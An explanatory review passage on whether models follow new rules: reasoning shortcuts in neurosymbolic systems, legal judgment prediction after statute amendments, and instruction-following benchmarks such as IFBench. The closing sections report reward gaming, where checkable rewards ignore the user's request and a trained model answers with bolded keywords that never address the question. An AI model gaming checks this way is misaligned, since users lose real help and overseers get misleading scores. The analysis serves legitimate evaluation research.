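The loss may even have trained the row-only network to accept column violations. A move that repeats a number in a column but not in a row counts as allowed under the row rule, so the second term pushes its score towards 1. This may be why Silvestri and colleagues gave that term a weight of 0.01 for the row-only network in 2020, compared with 1 for the network with both rules. The architecture doesn't help either, because the 1,000 inputs don't mark which cells form a column.

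The column rule was also present in the data, since every finished square obeys it. A cleaner test would train on squares that obey the row rule but break the column rule, then count column violations. If a network taught only the row rule made fewer column violations than one taught no rules, something from the row rule would have carried over to columns. The table of violations doesn't include a network taught only the row rule, so it can't show whether this happens, even for ordinary squares.

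### Right answers from wrong concepts

In a Latin square, the inputs are already the symbols that the rules refer to. A self-driving car has only camera images, so its network must learn to recognise pedestrians before it can apply a rule about them. In many neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logic, a network estimates which concepts are present, such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and a reasoning layer then applies the rule to those concepts. In DeepProbLog, one such system, the probability of "stop" is the total probability of the concept combinations for which the rule requires stopping.

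Developers can replace the rule in this design's reasoning layer at test time without retraining the network, an advantage over the outcome predictors of De Santis and colleagues. This works only if the concepts mean what their names suggest. But developers usually train the system only on final answers, such as "stop" and "go", because labelling every concept in every image is expensive.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, study what they call reasoning shortcuts. A network has learned a shortcut if it fits the training answers as well as possible but its concepts don't match the real ones. Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and the network has swapped the two concepts, so it reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian and vice versa. If the developers then change the rule to "stop only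 for pedestrians" for an ambulance in an emergency, the ambulance will stop at red lights but not for pedestrians.

| Really in the scene | Network reports | Old rule: correct / network | New rule: correct / network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Neither | Go / go | Go / go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop / stop | Stop / **go** |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop / stop | Go / **stop** |
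| Both | Both | Stop / stop | Stop / stop |

The swapped network is right in all four situations under the old rule, so testing on those answers could not reveal the problem. Under the new rule it is wrong in two situations, because it stops the ambulance at a red light when nobody is in the road and drives at a pedestrian when there is no red light.

A compliance check can miss this if it relies on the network's own concepts, because judged by those concepts, the answer follows the new rule in all four rows. Testers have to compare the answer with what is in the scene.

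This failure differs from satisfying rules by always predicting the same outcome, because the network answers the original task correctly. It can't affect the conditions in De Santis and colleagues' rules, because ordinary code checks them. It could occur if a hospital's network had to work out a condition from free-text notes, such as whether a patient went home within the past week.

### When shortcuts exist

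Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting shortcuts before anyone trains a network. Let $g$ be the real combination of concepts in a scene, $\alpha(g)$ the combination that the network reports, and $\beta$ the rule that turns a combination into an answer. The number of ways to report concepts and still get every training answer right is

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\}$$

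where $\mathcal{A}$ contains every mapping the network can learn, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer. One of the $N$ mappings is the correct one, and the rest are shortcuts.

In the driving example, the network has to report "neither" correctly, because no other combination leads to "go". It can report each of the other three combinations as any of the three, since they all lead to "stop". That gives $3^3 = 27$ mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. Only $1 \times 2 \times 2 = 4$ of the 27 also give the right answers under the emergency rule, because the network then has to report "red light only" correctly and can report each of the two combinations with a pedestrian as either of those two.

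The formula also shows what developers can change to prevent shortcuts. A rule that gives a different answer for every combination allows no shortcuts. Training data with more combinations adds conditions that a mapping must meet. A loss that penalises wrong concepts can rule out mappings that the answers alone allow, and the architecture can make some mappings impossible to learn. More data isn't always enough, since the 26 shortcuts above exist even if the training set contains every combination.

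Marconato and colleagues confirmed this on two small tasks whose training sets contained every combination: deciding whether the sum of three bits is odd, and adding two handwritten digits. They trained DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks until each had 30 runs that fitted the answers almost perfectly. Between 82.9% and 100% of those runs had learned a shortcut. No runs learned one when the architecture processed each bit or digit separately. Separate processing would also leave only the correct mapping in the driving example, but pedestrians and traffic lights appear in the same image of a street scene.

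*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a benchmark that includes a tool based on the formula. For a rule that requires three bits all to be 1, the tool finds 6 mappings that give the right answers on a full training set. For the odd-or-even rule, it finds 24 with a full training set and 192 with a single training example. Developers can therefore find out whether a task is ambiguous before they train a model.

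*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows that checking only for swapped pairs isn't enough to tell whether a network classifies its inputs correctly. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues discuss this result in their overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025, updated 2026). Suppose a network is given two hand signs from rock, paper, scissors and learns to predict the winner. If it swaps rock and paper, it gets the winner wrong whenever those two meet. But if it classifies rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, it predicts the right winner every time.

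### Accuracy under a changed rule

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the ambulance scenario with computer-generated street scenes. They trained models on ordinary traffic rules, then scored them on scenes where an emergency allows the vehicle to cross red lights. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Actions, original rules | Actions, emergency rule | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
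| DeepProbLog | 80 | 62 | 49 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 82 | 72 | 46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 45 | 61 |
| Plain neural network | 93 | 47 | 44 |
| Network using CLIP | 90 | 81 | 43 |

A concept bottleneck model also predicts concepts first, but it learns from data how to turn them into actions, and it was trained with labels for some of the concepts. CLIP is an image model that OpenAI trained on a large collection of captioned images.

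DeepProbLog and the Logic Tensor Network lost 18 and 10 points, and their low concept scores make shortcuts a likely cause. But the other rows complicate this explanation. The last two models go straight from image to action and have no reasoning layer where the new rule could be added, so they were never given it. The one using CLIP still scored 81, higher than both systems that apply explicit rules. Presumably the two sets of rules agree in many of the test scenes, so a model that recognises the scene well can score highly while following the old rules. The concept bottleneck model had the highest concept score but the lowest score under the emergency rule.

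A better test would score only the scenes where the two rules require different actions. It would also include a version of DeepProbLog that receives the correct concepts, to show how much of the error comes from wrong concepts.

### Labelling the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some training images and penalise the network for getting them wrong. Marconato and colleagues tried this in 2023 on BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images with 21 concepts and four possible actions. They also tried an entropy term, which encourages the network to use all the values of each concept equally often. The F1 scores for DeepProbLog were:

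| Training | Actions | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points, to 60.5, but lowered the action score by about 3 points. The concept score is still low, partly because the labels are poor. For instance, annotators marked the relevant concepts as missing in many images where a left turn is safe.

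The effect of these remedies also depends on the system. For a digit-addition task, Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, so that the networks could confuse even and odd digits and still get the sums right. Without a remedy, a Logic Tensor Network scored 98.1 on the sums and 0.3 on the digits. Concept labels alone left the digit score at 0.2, but labels and the entropy term together raised it to 98.6. When semantic loss was used instead of the Logic Tensor Network, the digit score with both remedies was only 41.5.

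Full labelling is rarely practical. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, and 21 yes/no concepts have about two million combinations. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) labels only a few examples of each concept and trains the network to recognise new cases by their similarity to those examples. This method learned significantly better concepts on both digit tasks and BDD-OIA, but the overview by Marconato and colleagues lists neither it nor ordinary concept labels as preventing all shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

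An extra rule can sometimes replace labels. If developers add the rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once, a network that detects a green light can no longer classify a pedestrian beside it as a red light. The rule helps only if the training images include pedestrians near green lights.

### Training on several tasks

Another remedy is to train the same concepts on several tasks, so that a shortcut has to work for all of them. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 with three pairs of digits. A network trained with semantic loss to predict only the sums scored 99.5 on the sums and 0 on the digits. When trained to predict both sums and products, it scored 99.8 on the digits. DeepProbLog also scored 99.8, and the Logic Tensor Network 98.3.

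The extra task has to separate the concepts that the network might confuse. The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives an example with two training images, one showing 4 and 5 and the other showing 3 and 2. A network that learns from the sums and from which digit is larger could still read the images as 3 and 6, and as 4 and 1. The overview mistakenly states that sums and products together leave only the correct reading. A network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Adding the comparison as a third task would rule out that swap.

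In the driving example, also training on the emergency rule would leave only the four mappings that always detect pedestrians correctly. But the ambulance's developers wanted a system that could follow that rule without training on it. To prepare it for rules that nobody has written yet, they would need to train it on other tasks that depend on telling pedestrians from red lights, and they would have to guess which distinctions future rules will need.

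### Making the network uncertain

If the training data can't determine what a concept means, the network's probabilities could at least reflect that uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as spreading probability evenly over all the concept combinations that the data can't distinguish. For a scene where the right answer is "stop", that means a probability of one third each for "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both".

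Most current systems can't represent this, because they treat concepts as independent. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of $p$ and "red light" a probability of $r$, the probability of stopping is

$$1 - (1 - p)(1 - r)$$

This equals 1 only if $p$ or $r$ is 1. To fit the training answers perfectly, the network must assign probability 1 to at least one concept, even though nothing in the data favours either one. With $p = r = 2/3$, the values that match the even spread, the probability of stopping is only 8/9, so training keeps pushing at least one of them towards 1.

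A method called BEARS works around this by training several networks that differ as much as possible and averaging their predictions. Other methods add a training term that rewards an even spread, or use a network that can represent dependent concepts. Disagreement between networks is a useful warning that requires no concept labels, but agreement is weaker evidence because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

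Expressing uncertainty doesn't teach a network the right concepts either. Under the emergency rule, a network with the ideal spread of probability would give a two-thirds chance of a pedestrian whether the scene contained a pedestrian or only a red light. The ambulance could slow down or hand control to its driver in both cases, but it couldn't confidently drive through the red light until someone had labelled enough scenes to distinguish the two concepts.

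## Predicting court judgments after the statute changes

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting, from the facts of a case, which article of law a court will apply and what sentence it will impose. Researchers train models for this task on past judgments, so the models learn the law in force at the time of those judgments. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite at least one provision that had changed or was no longer in force by September 2026.

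The usual data sets are little help in studying how well models predict judgments after a statute changes. Judgments in CAIL2018, a large Chinese collection, carry no dates, so models trained on it can't account for changes in the law, according to *Chinese AI and Law dataset (CAIL2018)*, a review by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 53 legal benchmarks and found that nine identify the version of the statute behind the right answer, but none scores models on whether they use that version.

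### Inventing amendments

Han and colleagues invented the amendments for LawShift. They divide an article of law into six components, shown here for a simplified, made-up theft article.

| Component | Theft article |
| --- | --- |
| Subject | A person aged 16 or over |
| Action | who secretly takes |
| Object | another person's property |
| Objective condition | worth more than 2,000 yuan |
| Subjective condition | intending to keep it |
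| Term sentence | faces up to three years in prison |

An amendment can widen or narrow an article's scope, add or remove a condition, or raise or lower the sentence it prescribes. Han and colleagues distinguish 31 types of revision within these three dimensions.

No court has ruled under an invented amendment, so Han and colleagues use metamorphic tests, which compare predictions before and after each revision. Suppose the legislature raises the threshold in the theft article from 2,000 to 5,000 yuan. A defendant who took a bicycle worth 3,000 yuan was guilty of theft under the old text but not under the new one, so the prediction should change. If the legislature instead keeps the threshold and extends the article to items in online games, the prediction should stay the same, because both versions cover ordinary property such as the bicycle.

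For each revision type, Han and colleagues' data set has separate files for the articles and the cases, before and after the revision. The revised versions are labeled "poisoned" in the file names. All 31 types share one training set, so the revised articles are rules supplied separately from the training data, at least for a large language model, which can read them in its prompt. A classifier that picks from a list of article numbers has learned what each number means from old cases, and editing an article doesn't change what it has learned.

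### Why the average pass rate misleads

Han and colleagues tested five models, from neural networks built for judgment prediction to large language models. How well the models adapted depended heavily on their architecture, but no type adapted reliably. The models did well on tests where the prediction should stay the same and poorly on those where it should change. The large language models adapted better only when the amendment changed the sentence. That may be the easiest kind of amendment to follow, because the model can predict the same article as before and take the new number from the amended text.

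A model that ignores the statute would produce the same overall pattern. Suppose 70 of 100 tests require the prediction to stay the same and 30 require it to change. The model that ignores the statute passes the 70 and fails the 30, so it scores 70%. Another model passes 50 of the 70 and 21 of the 30, so it scores 71%, almost the same, even though it follows most of the amendments and the first model follows none. Reporting the two pass rates separately would show this difference. Testers could also pair the tests and count an amendment as passed only if the model is right on both a case where the prediction should change and one where it should not. The first model would then score 0%, and the second about 50% if its errors are independent.

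Han and colleagues also compared explicit edits with implicit ones, which express a change in different words. For a case about a bicycle, an explicit edit to the theft article might exempt "bicycles" and an implicit one "two-wheeled vehicles without an engine". All five models did better on the explicit edits. Han and colleagues suggest that the models may be matching keywords instead of interpreting the new text. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *TW-LegalBench*, attribute the failures to models relying on outdated legal concepts from their training data. Both explanations could be true, since a model that doesn't recognise an amendment as relevant has only the old law to apply.

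*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on environmental law enforcement, uses GPT-5.5 to amend provisions by changing penalty conditions, fine ranges or aggravating circumstances. The tested model then judges the same facts under the original provision and under the amended one. Because the facts stay the same, a changed answer is easier to attribute to the provision. Generating amendments with a model produces many rules with little effort, but someone still has to check that each amendment changes the outcome of the case.

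### Real amendments with a known answer

No model can have seen an invented amendment during training, but the expected answer comes from the testers rather than a court. Akarajaradwong and colleagues avoid this problem by testing models on past law. Each of their 1,670 items comes from a real decision, and the right answer is what the court decided under the law at the time. They give a model the sections that the court relied on, either in the version then in force or in today's version.

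In a 2014 case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from Thailand's Social Security Fund. The court refused because the 1999 text did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model agreed with the court when given the 1999 text, but awarded the sister the money when given the current text. The second answer is wrong for the case, but it shows that the model was following the statute it was given.

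Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran this comparison with 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A panel of three language models graded the answers on the 0-to-10 scale that Thai bar examiners use. The table shows how much scores dropped on average when the models read the current text instead of the text in force at the time.

| What happened to the cited law | Items | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
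| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amendment changed only the wording | 331 | None |
| Amendment changed the rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repeal | 424 | 0.79 |

The two middle rows correspond to LawShift's two kinds of test, but they use real amendments. One of the wording changes replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a section on dividing property after divorce, and the models handled changes like that well. Their scores fell when the rule itself was different, so on average they do respond to the meaning of the supplied text. These results are more encouraging than LawShift's, though the tasks and models differ.

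The effect is small, however. With the correct text, the models' verdicts agreed with the court only 1.6 percentage points more often on amended law, and most of the improvement was in the reasoning. Some amendments probably matter little to the verdict, and the amended group includes the wording changes. A small loss can also be a sign of a weak model, since a model that ignored the supplied text would lose nothing. OpenThaiGPT, which had one of the two lowest scores with the correct text, lost 0.09 points on amended law, while the two strongest models each lost 0.45.

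The items in the repealed group compare having a rule with not having it, because today's statute book has no text for a repealed section. Supplying the rule raised scores by 0.79 points on average and by 1.35 for the strongest model, Muse Glimmer. None of the 13 models scored above 5.8, even when given all the right sections. Newer proprietary models do better, and the best reached 7.78 with a tool for searching the law in force, but the comparison between old and current text doesn't include them.

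*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) gives some evidence on what happens when users rely on what a chatbot already knows. The study tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI and Perplexity on 60 contract-law cases. On two sets of ten cases about long-established principles, such as offer and acceptance, the chatbots got 80% to 100% right. On ten cases about India's Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of 2018 and related developments, they got 70%, 60% and 50%. The study attributes this to "precedent overfitting", meaning that decades of older decisions outweigh a recent statute in what the models learned. That is plausible, and it is the same problem as in the example of the hospital with its new seven-day rule. But the evidence is thin, because seven right answers out of ten have a 95% Wilson interval of 40% to 89%, and the newer cases may be harder. A useful control would be to ask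 the chatbots to decide the same cases under the law before 2018.

### When the old rule still applies

Courts often have to judge an act by the law in force when it took place, even if the trial comes years later. A model that always applied the newest statute would do well on LawShift's tests of change, but it would misjudge cases that fall under an earlier version. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests whether models can tell which version governs a case in Korean law.

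The model gets a summary of a judgment, a description of how the law changed, and two reference dates. It must then choose the timing under which a court would reach the same result. One item concerns a doctor whom a court convicted of performing an abortion. The first date, A1, is when the Constitutional Court upheld the abortion provisions, and the second, A2, is when it found them unconstitutional, after which they lost their effect retroactively. The options are:

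- a retrial, with the act before A1 and the earlier final judgment between A1 and A2
- a retrial, with both between A1 and A2
- an act and a trial both before A1
- an act and a trial both after A2

Only the third option is consistent with a conviction. In the fourth, the offence no longer exists, and in the first two, a court rehears the case after the provisions have lost their effect.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would get 25%. The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

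| Model | Old norm governs | New norm governs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 5.3 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 42.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 50.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 49.3 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal effort | 20.0 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 72.0 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 6.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 48.0 | 58.0 |

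Every model did better when the new norm governed. Jung and colleagues explain that these items are simpler because the model can just apply the law as it stands after the change, whereas the old norm requires it to consider the dates of the act and the trial together. But a model that found the old-norm items too hard and guessed would still get about 25% right. GPT-5 at minimal effort got 5.3% and Llama got none, so both were favoring a particular wrong answer. They may have favored the new norm, which the prompt had just described. A preference for a certain answer letter is also possible, since Jung and colleagues mention shuffling the options only for another task.

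Raising reasoning effort from minimal to low increased GPT-5's score on the old norm by 37 points and Gemini's by 52. Raising it from low to high added less than 7 points for GPT-5, or three or four of the roughly 50 items in each column. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores themselves are probably out of date, but the gap between the columns is a good reason to report them separately. For example, GPT-5's average at minimal effort is 32.7%, which looks slightly better than guessing but averages two very different results.

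Only 8 of the 100 items involve an amended statute. Another 44 involve provisions that the Constitutional Court struck down, and 48 involve the Supreme Court changing its own interpretation. CALRK-Bench therefore mainly tests reasoning about dates when the prompt describes the change, and provides little evidence of whether models can apply an amended text.

### Splitting cases at a historical break

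*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) trains models on Ukrainian court judgments from one period and tests them on judgments from another, whereas researchers in the earlier tests control which rule the model sees. The models use the facts of a case to predict whether the court granted the claim in full, granted it in part or dismissed it. The periods are 2008–2013, before the war; 2014–2021, from the annexation of Crimea through a major judicial reform; and 2022–2026, after the full-scale invasion brought martial law. The data set has about 428,000 civil and commercial decisions.

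The table gives F1 scores for the smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model that Ovcharov fine-tuned on each period separately.

| Training period | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The model trained on pre-war cases loses 20.3 points when tested on cases from the latest period, and the larger version loses 27.2. Outdated training explains only part of this drop, because the latest cases are harder for every model. Even a model trained on that period scores only 60.3. The pre-war model scores 13.4 points below that, and the corresponding gap for the larger version is 18.1 points.

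It's hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from new rules. The war closed courts in occupied areas and changed which disputes people brought. Software assigned the outcome labels by searching for set phrases, so a change in how judges write could also look like a change in the law. Ovcharov attributes part of the drop to martial law and new offences such as collaboration with the enemy, but criminal charges can't explain much in a data set of civil and commercial cases.

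A model trained on recent judgments scores 69.3 on pre-war cases, slightly more than the model trained on pre-war cases. It should have done badly on them if new rules had reversed the outcomes of familiar kinds of case. Ovcharov concludes that legal language is additive, with new law building on the old and seldom abolishing it. If so, the split mostly tests how models handle unfamiliar kinds of case, and it provides little evidence about whether they can follow a rule like the hospital's, which requires a different answer for cases that look just like the old ones.

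Ovcharov also tried adding knowledge through training text, by testing versions of the model further pretrained on 689 GB of legal documents. Their scores fell only 11 to 12 points between the first and last periods, but mainly because they started lower. On the latest cases, the larger legal model scored 42.0 and the larger general one 41.0, while the smaller legal model scored 9 points below its general counterpart. The legal documents were mostly in English, so the experiment tested the effect of general legal knowledge, not of teaching a model Ukraine's new rules.

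Retraining on newer judgments worked much better. When the larger general model trained on the three periods in order, its score on the latest cases rose from 41.6 to 60.6, and it kept its accuracy on the oldest cases. Training in reverse order lowered its score on the latest cases by 12.2 points. A court system can retrain a model this way only after judges have decided enough cases under the new law, so retraining does not help on the day an amendment takes effect.

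### Turning statutes into rules a solver can check

Formal rules could help sooner, because developers can write them as soon as the legislature publishes the text. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes LexGuard, a system that uses such rules for Chinese criminal law. A language model translates statutes and judicial interpretations into logical conditions, such as the required conduct, intent and harm, each linked to a range of penalties. Automatic checks then look for contradictions and confirm that known cases trigger the expected articles.

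For each new case, two copies of the language model act as prosecutor and defence. They extract facts from the case description and propose articles that might apply. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then rejects any article whose conditions the facts don't meet. If the two sides' facts conflict, the solver identifies the conflict and the two copies reexamine the case.

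LexGuard's solver seems to matter a great deal. On a collection of real cases, the full system had an F1 score of 79.0 for finding the specific articles that apply, compared with 61.0 without the solver. GPT-5.2, the model inside LexGuard, scored 69.9 on its own in the same comparison and 75.5 in another on the same collection. The full system therefore gains between 3.5 and 9 points over the model alone, and its other parts lower the score unless the solver corrects them. The system found 77% of the correct articles with the solver and 56% without it. Rejecting articles can't raise that share by itself, so much of the benefit probably comes from sending the agents back to the facts.

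Chen, Cai and colleagues also test whether predictions change when, and only when, they should. In "should-change" tests, they edit a legally important fact, for example by turning an intentional act into a negligent one. In "should-not-change" tests, they add distractions, such as an irrelevant expert opinion or a statute that doesn't apply. All scores are percentages.

| Test and measure | GPT-5.2 | LexGuard |
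| --- | --- | --- |
| Should change: prediction changed | 74.3 | 83.5 |
| Should change: statute correctness | 69.1 | 77.0 |
| Should not change: prediction stayed the same | 5.7 | 26.0 |
| Should not change: F1 for applicable statutes | 40.1 | 55.9 |

LexGuard is better on every measure, but its prediction still changed in about three quarters of the tests where it should have stayed the same. The measure in the first row has the opposite weakness to LawShift's average. Chen, Cai and colleagues define it as the share of cases in which the prediction differs after the edit, so a change to a wrong answer counts as a success. GPT-5.2 changes its prediction under almost any distraction, and some of its 74.3% may come from the same instability. Statute correctness is a safer guide, and on that measure LexGuard's lead shrinks to about 3 points, because a plain prompt with a few worked examples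 reached 73.6%.

These experiments change the facts but not the statutes, so they show that formal rules help a model apply existing law but don't test whether the rules help it follow an amendment. LexGuard should suit amendments well, since developers can replace one article's conditions without retraining. It could still fail if the agents misread the facts, much as a network with the wrong concepts misapplies a correct rule. The language model that translates the amended article might also fill gaps with the old version it learned in training.

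LawShift's revised articles would make a good test of this. One copy of GPT-5.2 could read the revised article as plain text, while LexGuard used it as logical conditions. Because the amendments are invented, the right predictions would often conflict with the real law that GPT-5.2 learned in training, so the results would show whether LexGuard follows the revised article or the real law.

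## Language models given output rules they were not trained on

Han and colleagues had to decide what each invented amendment implied for a case before they could score a model on it. By contrast, a short program can check rules about the form of an answer, such as "write at most 100 words", so researchers can test many of these rules with little effort and use the same programs in training. Training a language model on some of these rules raises its score on others that are given only in the prompt. However, a large part of the gain seems to come from answers that neglect the user's request.

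### IFBench and its rules

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts built from 25 templates for rules about features such as length, keywords and format. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned those 25 templates rather than how to follow rules in general. In July 2025 they released their 58 test rules as the benchmark IFBench, with 300 prompts. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on it.

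Most of the prompts combine a real user's request to a chatbot with one or two of the rules. The requests come from conversations that were not public, and people checked that each rule made sense for its request. Eleven of the 58 rules are complete tasks in themselves, such as counting from 10 to 50 but printing only multiples of 7.

One rule limits how many times any word may appear in the answer, for example to five. A program can check this by splitting the answer into words, counting how often each one occurs, and returning "pass" if no count exceeds five. Because the program checks only the answer, any one-word answer passes, whatever the user asked.

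IFBench has 58 rules and only about five prompts for each, so correlation between prompts under the same rule adds only a little to the standard error of its scores. If that correlation is 0.1, the standard error of a score near 45% is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for independent prompts.

### Training with checkable rewards

The training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each prompt, the model writes several answers (16 in most of Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments), and the checking programs score them. An algorithm called GRPO then makes the answers that scored above the prompt's average more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to write example answers, so only computing time limits the number of prompts.

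Pyatkin and colleagues usually combined their 29 training rules, a set they call IFTrain, with IFEval's 25 templates. They appended up to six rules to each request and excluded combinations that contradict each other. For a prompt with $n$ rules, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the result of the check for rule $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that developers can set. If each passed check counts as 1 and the multipliers and weights are also 1, an answer that satisfies four of five rules gets a reward of 4. The sum matters when a prompt is hard. If none of the 16 answers satisfies all five rules, an all-or-nothing reward is zero for every answer and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The sum still separates an answer that satisfies four rules from one that satisfies two.

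Nothing in the sum depends on whether the answer does what the user asked.

### Gains on the new rules

Pyatkin and colleagues report that training raised Tülu-3-8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. In their tables, 82.4 and 28.9 are the scores of the finished Tülu 3 model, but training started from an earlier version that scored 81.1 and 25.5. The tables also give the final IFBench score as 44.6, a difference of four prompts out of 300. One table lists 45.9 as the score of a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the 45.9 in the text may be a mix-up. The IFBench gain from 25.5 to 44.6 is about 19 points.

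The gain varied a lot between kinds of rule:

| Kind of IFBench rule | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts, such as "include exactly five numbers" | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format, such as "end every sentence with an emoji" | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Words, such as "use only words whose length is a prime number" | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Sentences, such as "make each sentence two words longer than the last" | 13.3 | 36.7 |

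Some of the test rules are not very new, though. Pyatkin and colleagues list all the rules, and several training rules have a close relative in the test:

| Training rule | Test rule |
| --- | --- |
| Put a keyword in a given sentence, at a given position | The same |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more letters |
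| Use no word more than once | Use no word more than a given number of times |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |

By a rough count, ten of the 58 test rules have a near-copy in IFTrain. If the prompts are spread evenly over the rules, going from complete failure to complete success on those ten would add 17 points, almost the entire gain. That is an extreme assumption, and near-copies can't easily explain the 29-point gain on format rules, few of which resemble anything in IFTrain. Scores for each rule would show how much the near-copies contributed, but Pyatkin and colleagues report scores only for broader groups of rules.

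Pyatkin and colleagues call IFBench out-of-domain for their training rules, while Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, treat it as in-distribution because IFTrain imitates the rules of IFEval and IFBench. Both descriptions are defensible, because most of the test rules have new wording, but all the rules still concern mechanical properties of the text that a short program can check.

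### Varying the training rules

Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the training set to see what helps models follow new rules. Appending up to five or six rules per prompt worked better than appending up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three rules and IFBench's at most two. They then trained on all 29 of their own rules plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's templates. Scores on IFEval, which tests those templates, were highest with all 25, but the number of templates made little difference to scores on IFBench, which tests new rules.

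Another experiment held out ranges of the numbers that appear in many templates, such as the limit in "use at most N sentences". One model was trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences, a second with limits of 1 to 20, and a third with a wider range that included 1 to 20. All three were tested with limits of 1 to 20. The first model consistently scored lowest on IFEval, while the third did as well as the second and often better. This resembles the failure of Lake and Baroni's network on repetition counts outside its training range, but there is a simpler explanation for at least the sentence limit. A model that usually writes ten sentences satisfies every limit from 20 to 40, so it can follow the training instructions without learning to count. A fairer test would use training limits as demanding as those in the test, for example by asking for *exactly* N sentences.

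Pyatkin and colleagues also removed whole categories of rules from training. Removing rules about length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while removing rules about upper and lower case, or about format, barely changed it. The small effect for case and format could be due to transfer from practice on other rules or to ability the model already had, and we can't tell which from this experiment. Before this training, the model already scored 94.2 on IFEval's format rules and 82.9 on its case rules, compared with 79.3 for keywords and 68.6 for length, so it had the least to learn about format and case.

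Reinforcement learning also had a smaller advantage on new rules. A controlled comparison trained the same version of Tülu 3 with either GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, or DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Both used the same prompts and checking programs. GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7, but on IFBench the scores were 30.6 and 29.3. This GRPO run also scored 14 points below the final model on IFBench, although the two were less than 3 points apart on IFEval. A good score on practised rules is evidently a poor guide to the score on new ones.

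Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did better on new rules. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model this way, starting from a version with no earlier chat training, and it scored 54.1 on IFBench. Tülu 3, built on the same Llama model, scored lower on IFBench (44.6) but higher on IFEval (92.2 compared with 88.2). The runs also differed in other ways, including the starting point and the permitted length of an answer, so the reasoning may not explain all of the improvement on IFBench.

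### Answers that neglect the task

The training made Tülu's answers less useful. Tülu's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so the model had not lost much knowledge. In one example, the user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most, and the rules require certain keywords, a minimum length and some highlighted text. The model's answer only repeats the keywords in bold and never mentions flowers or prices.

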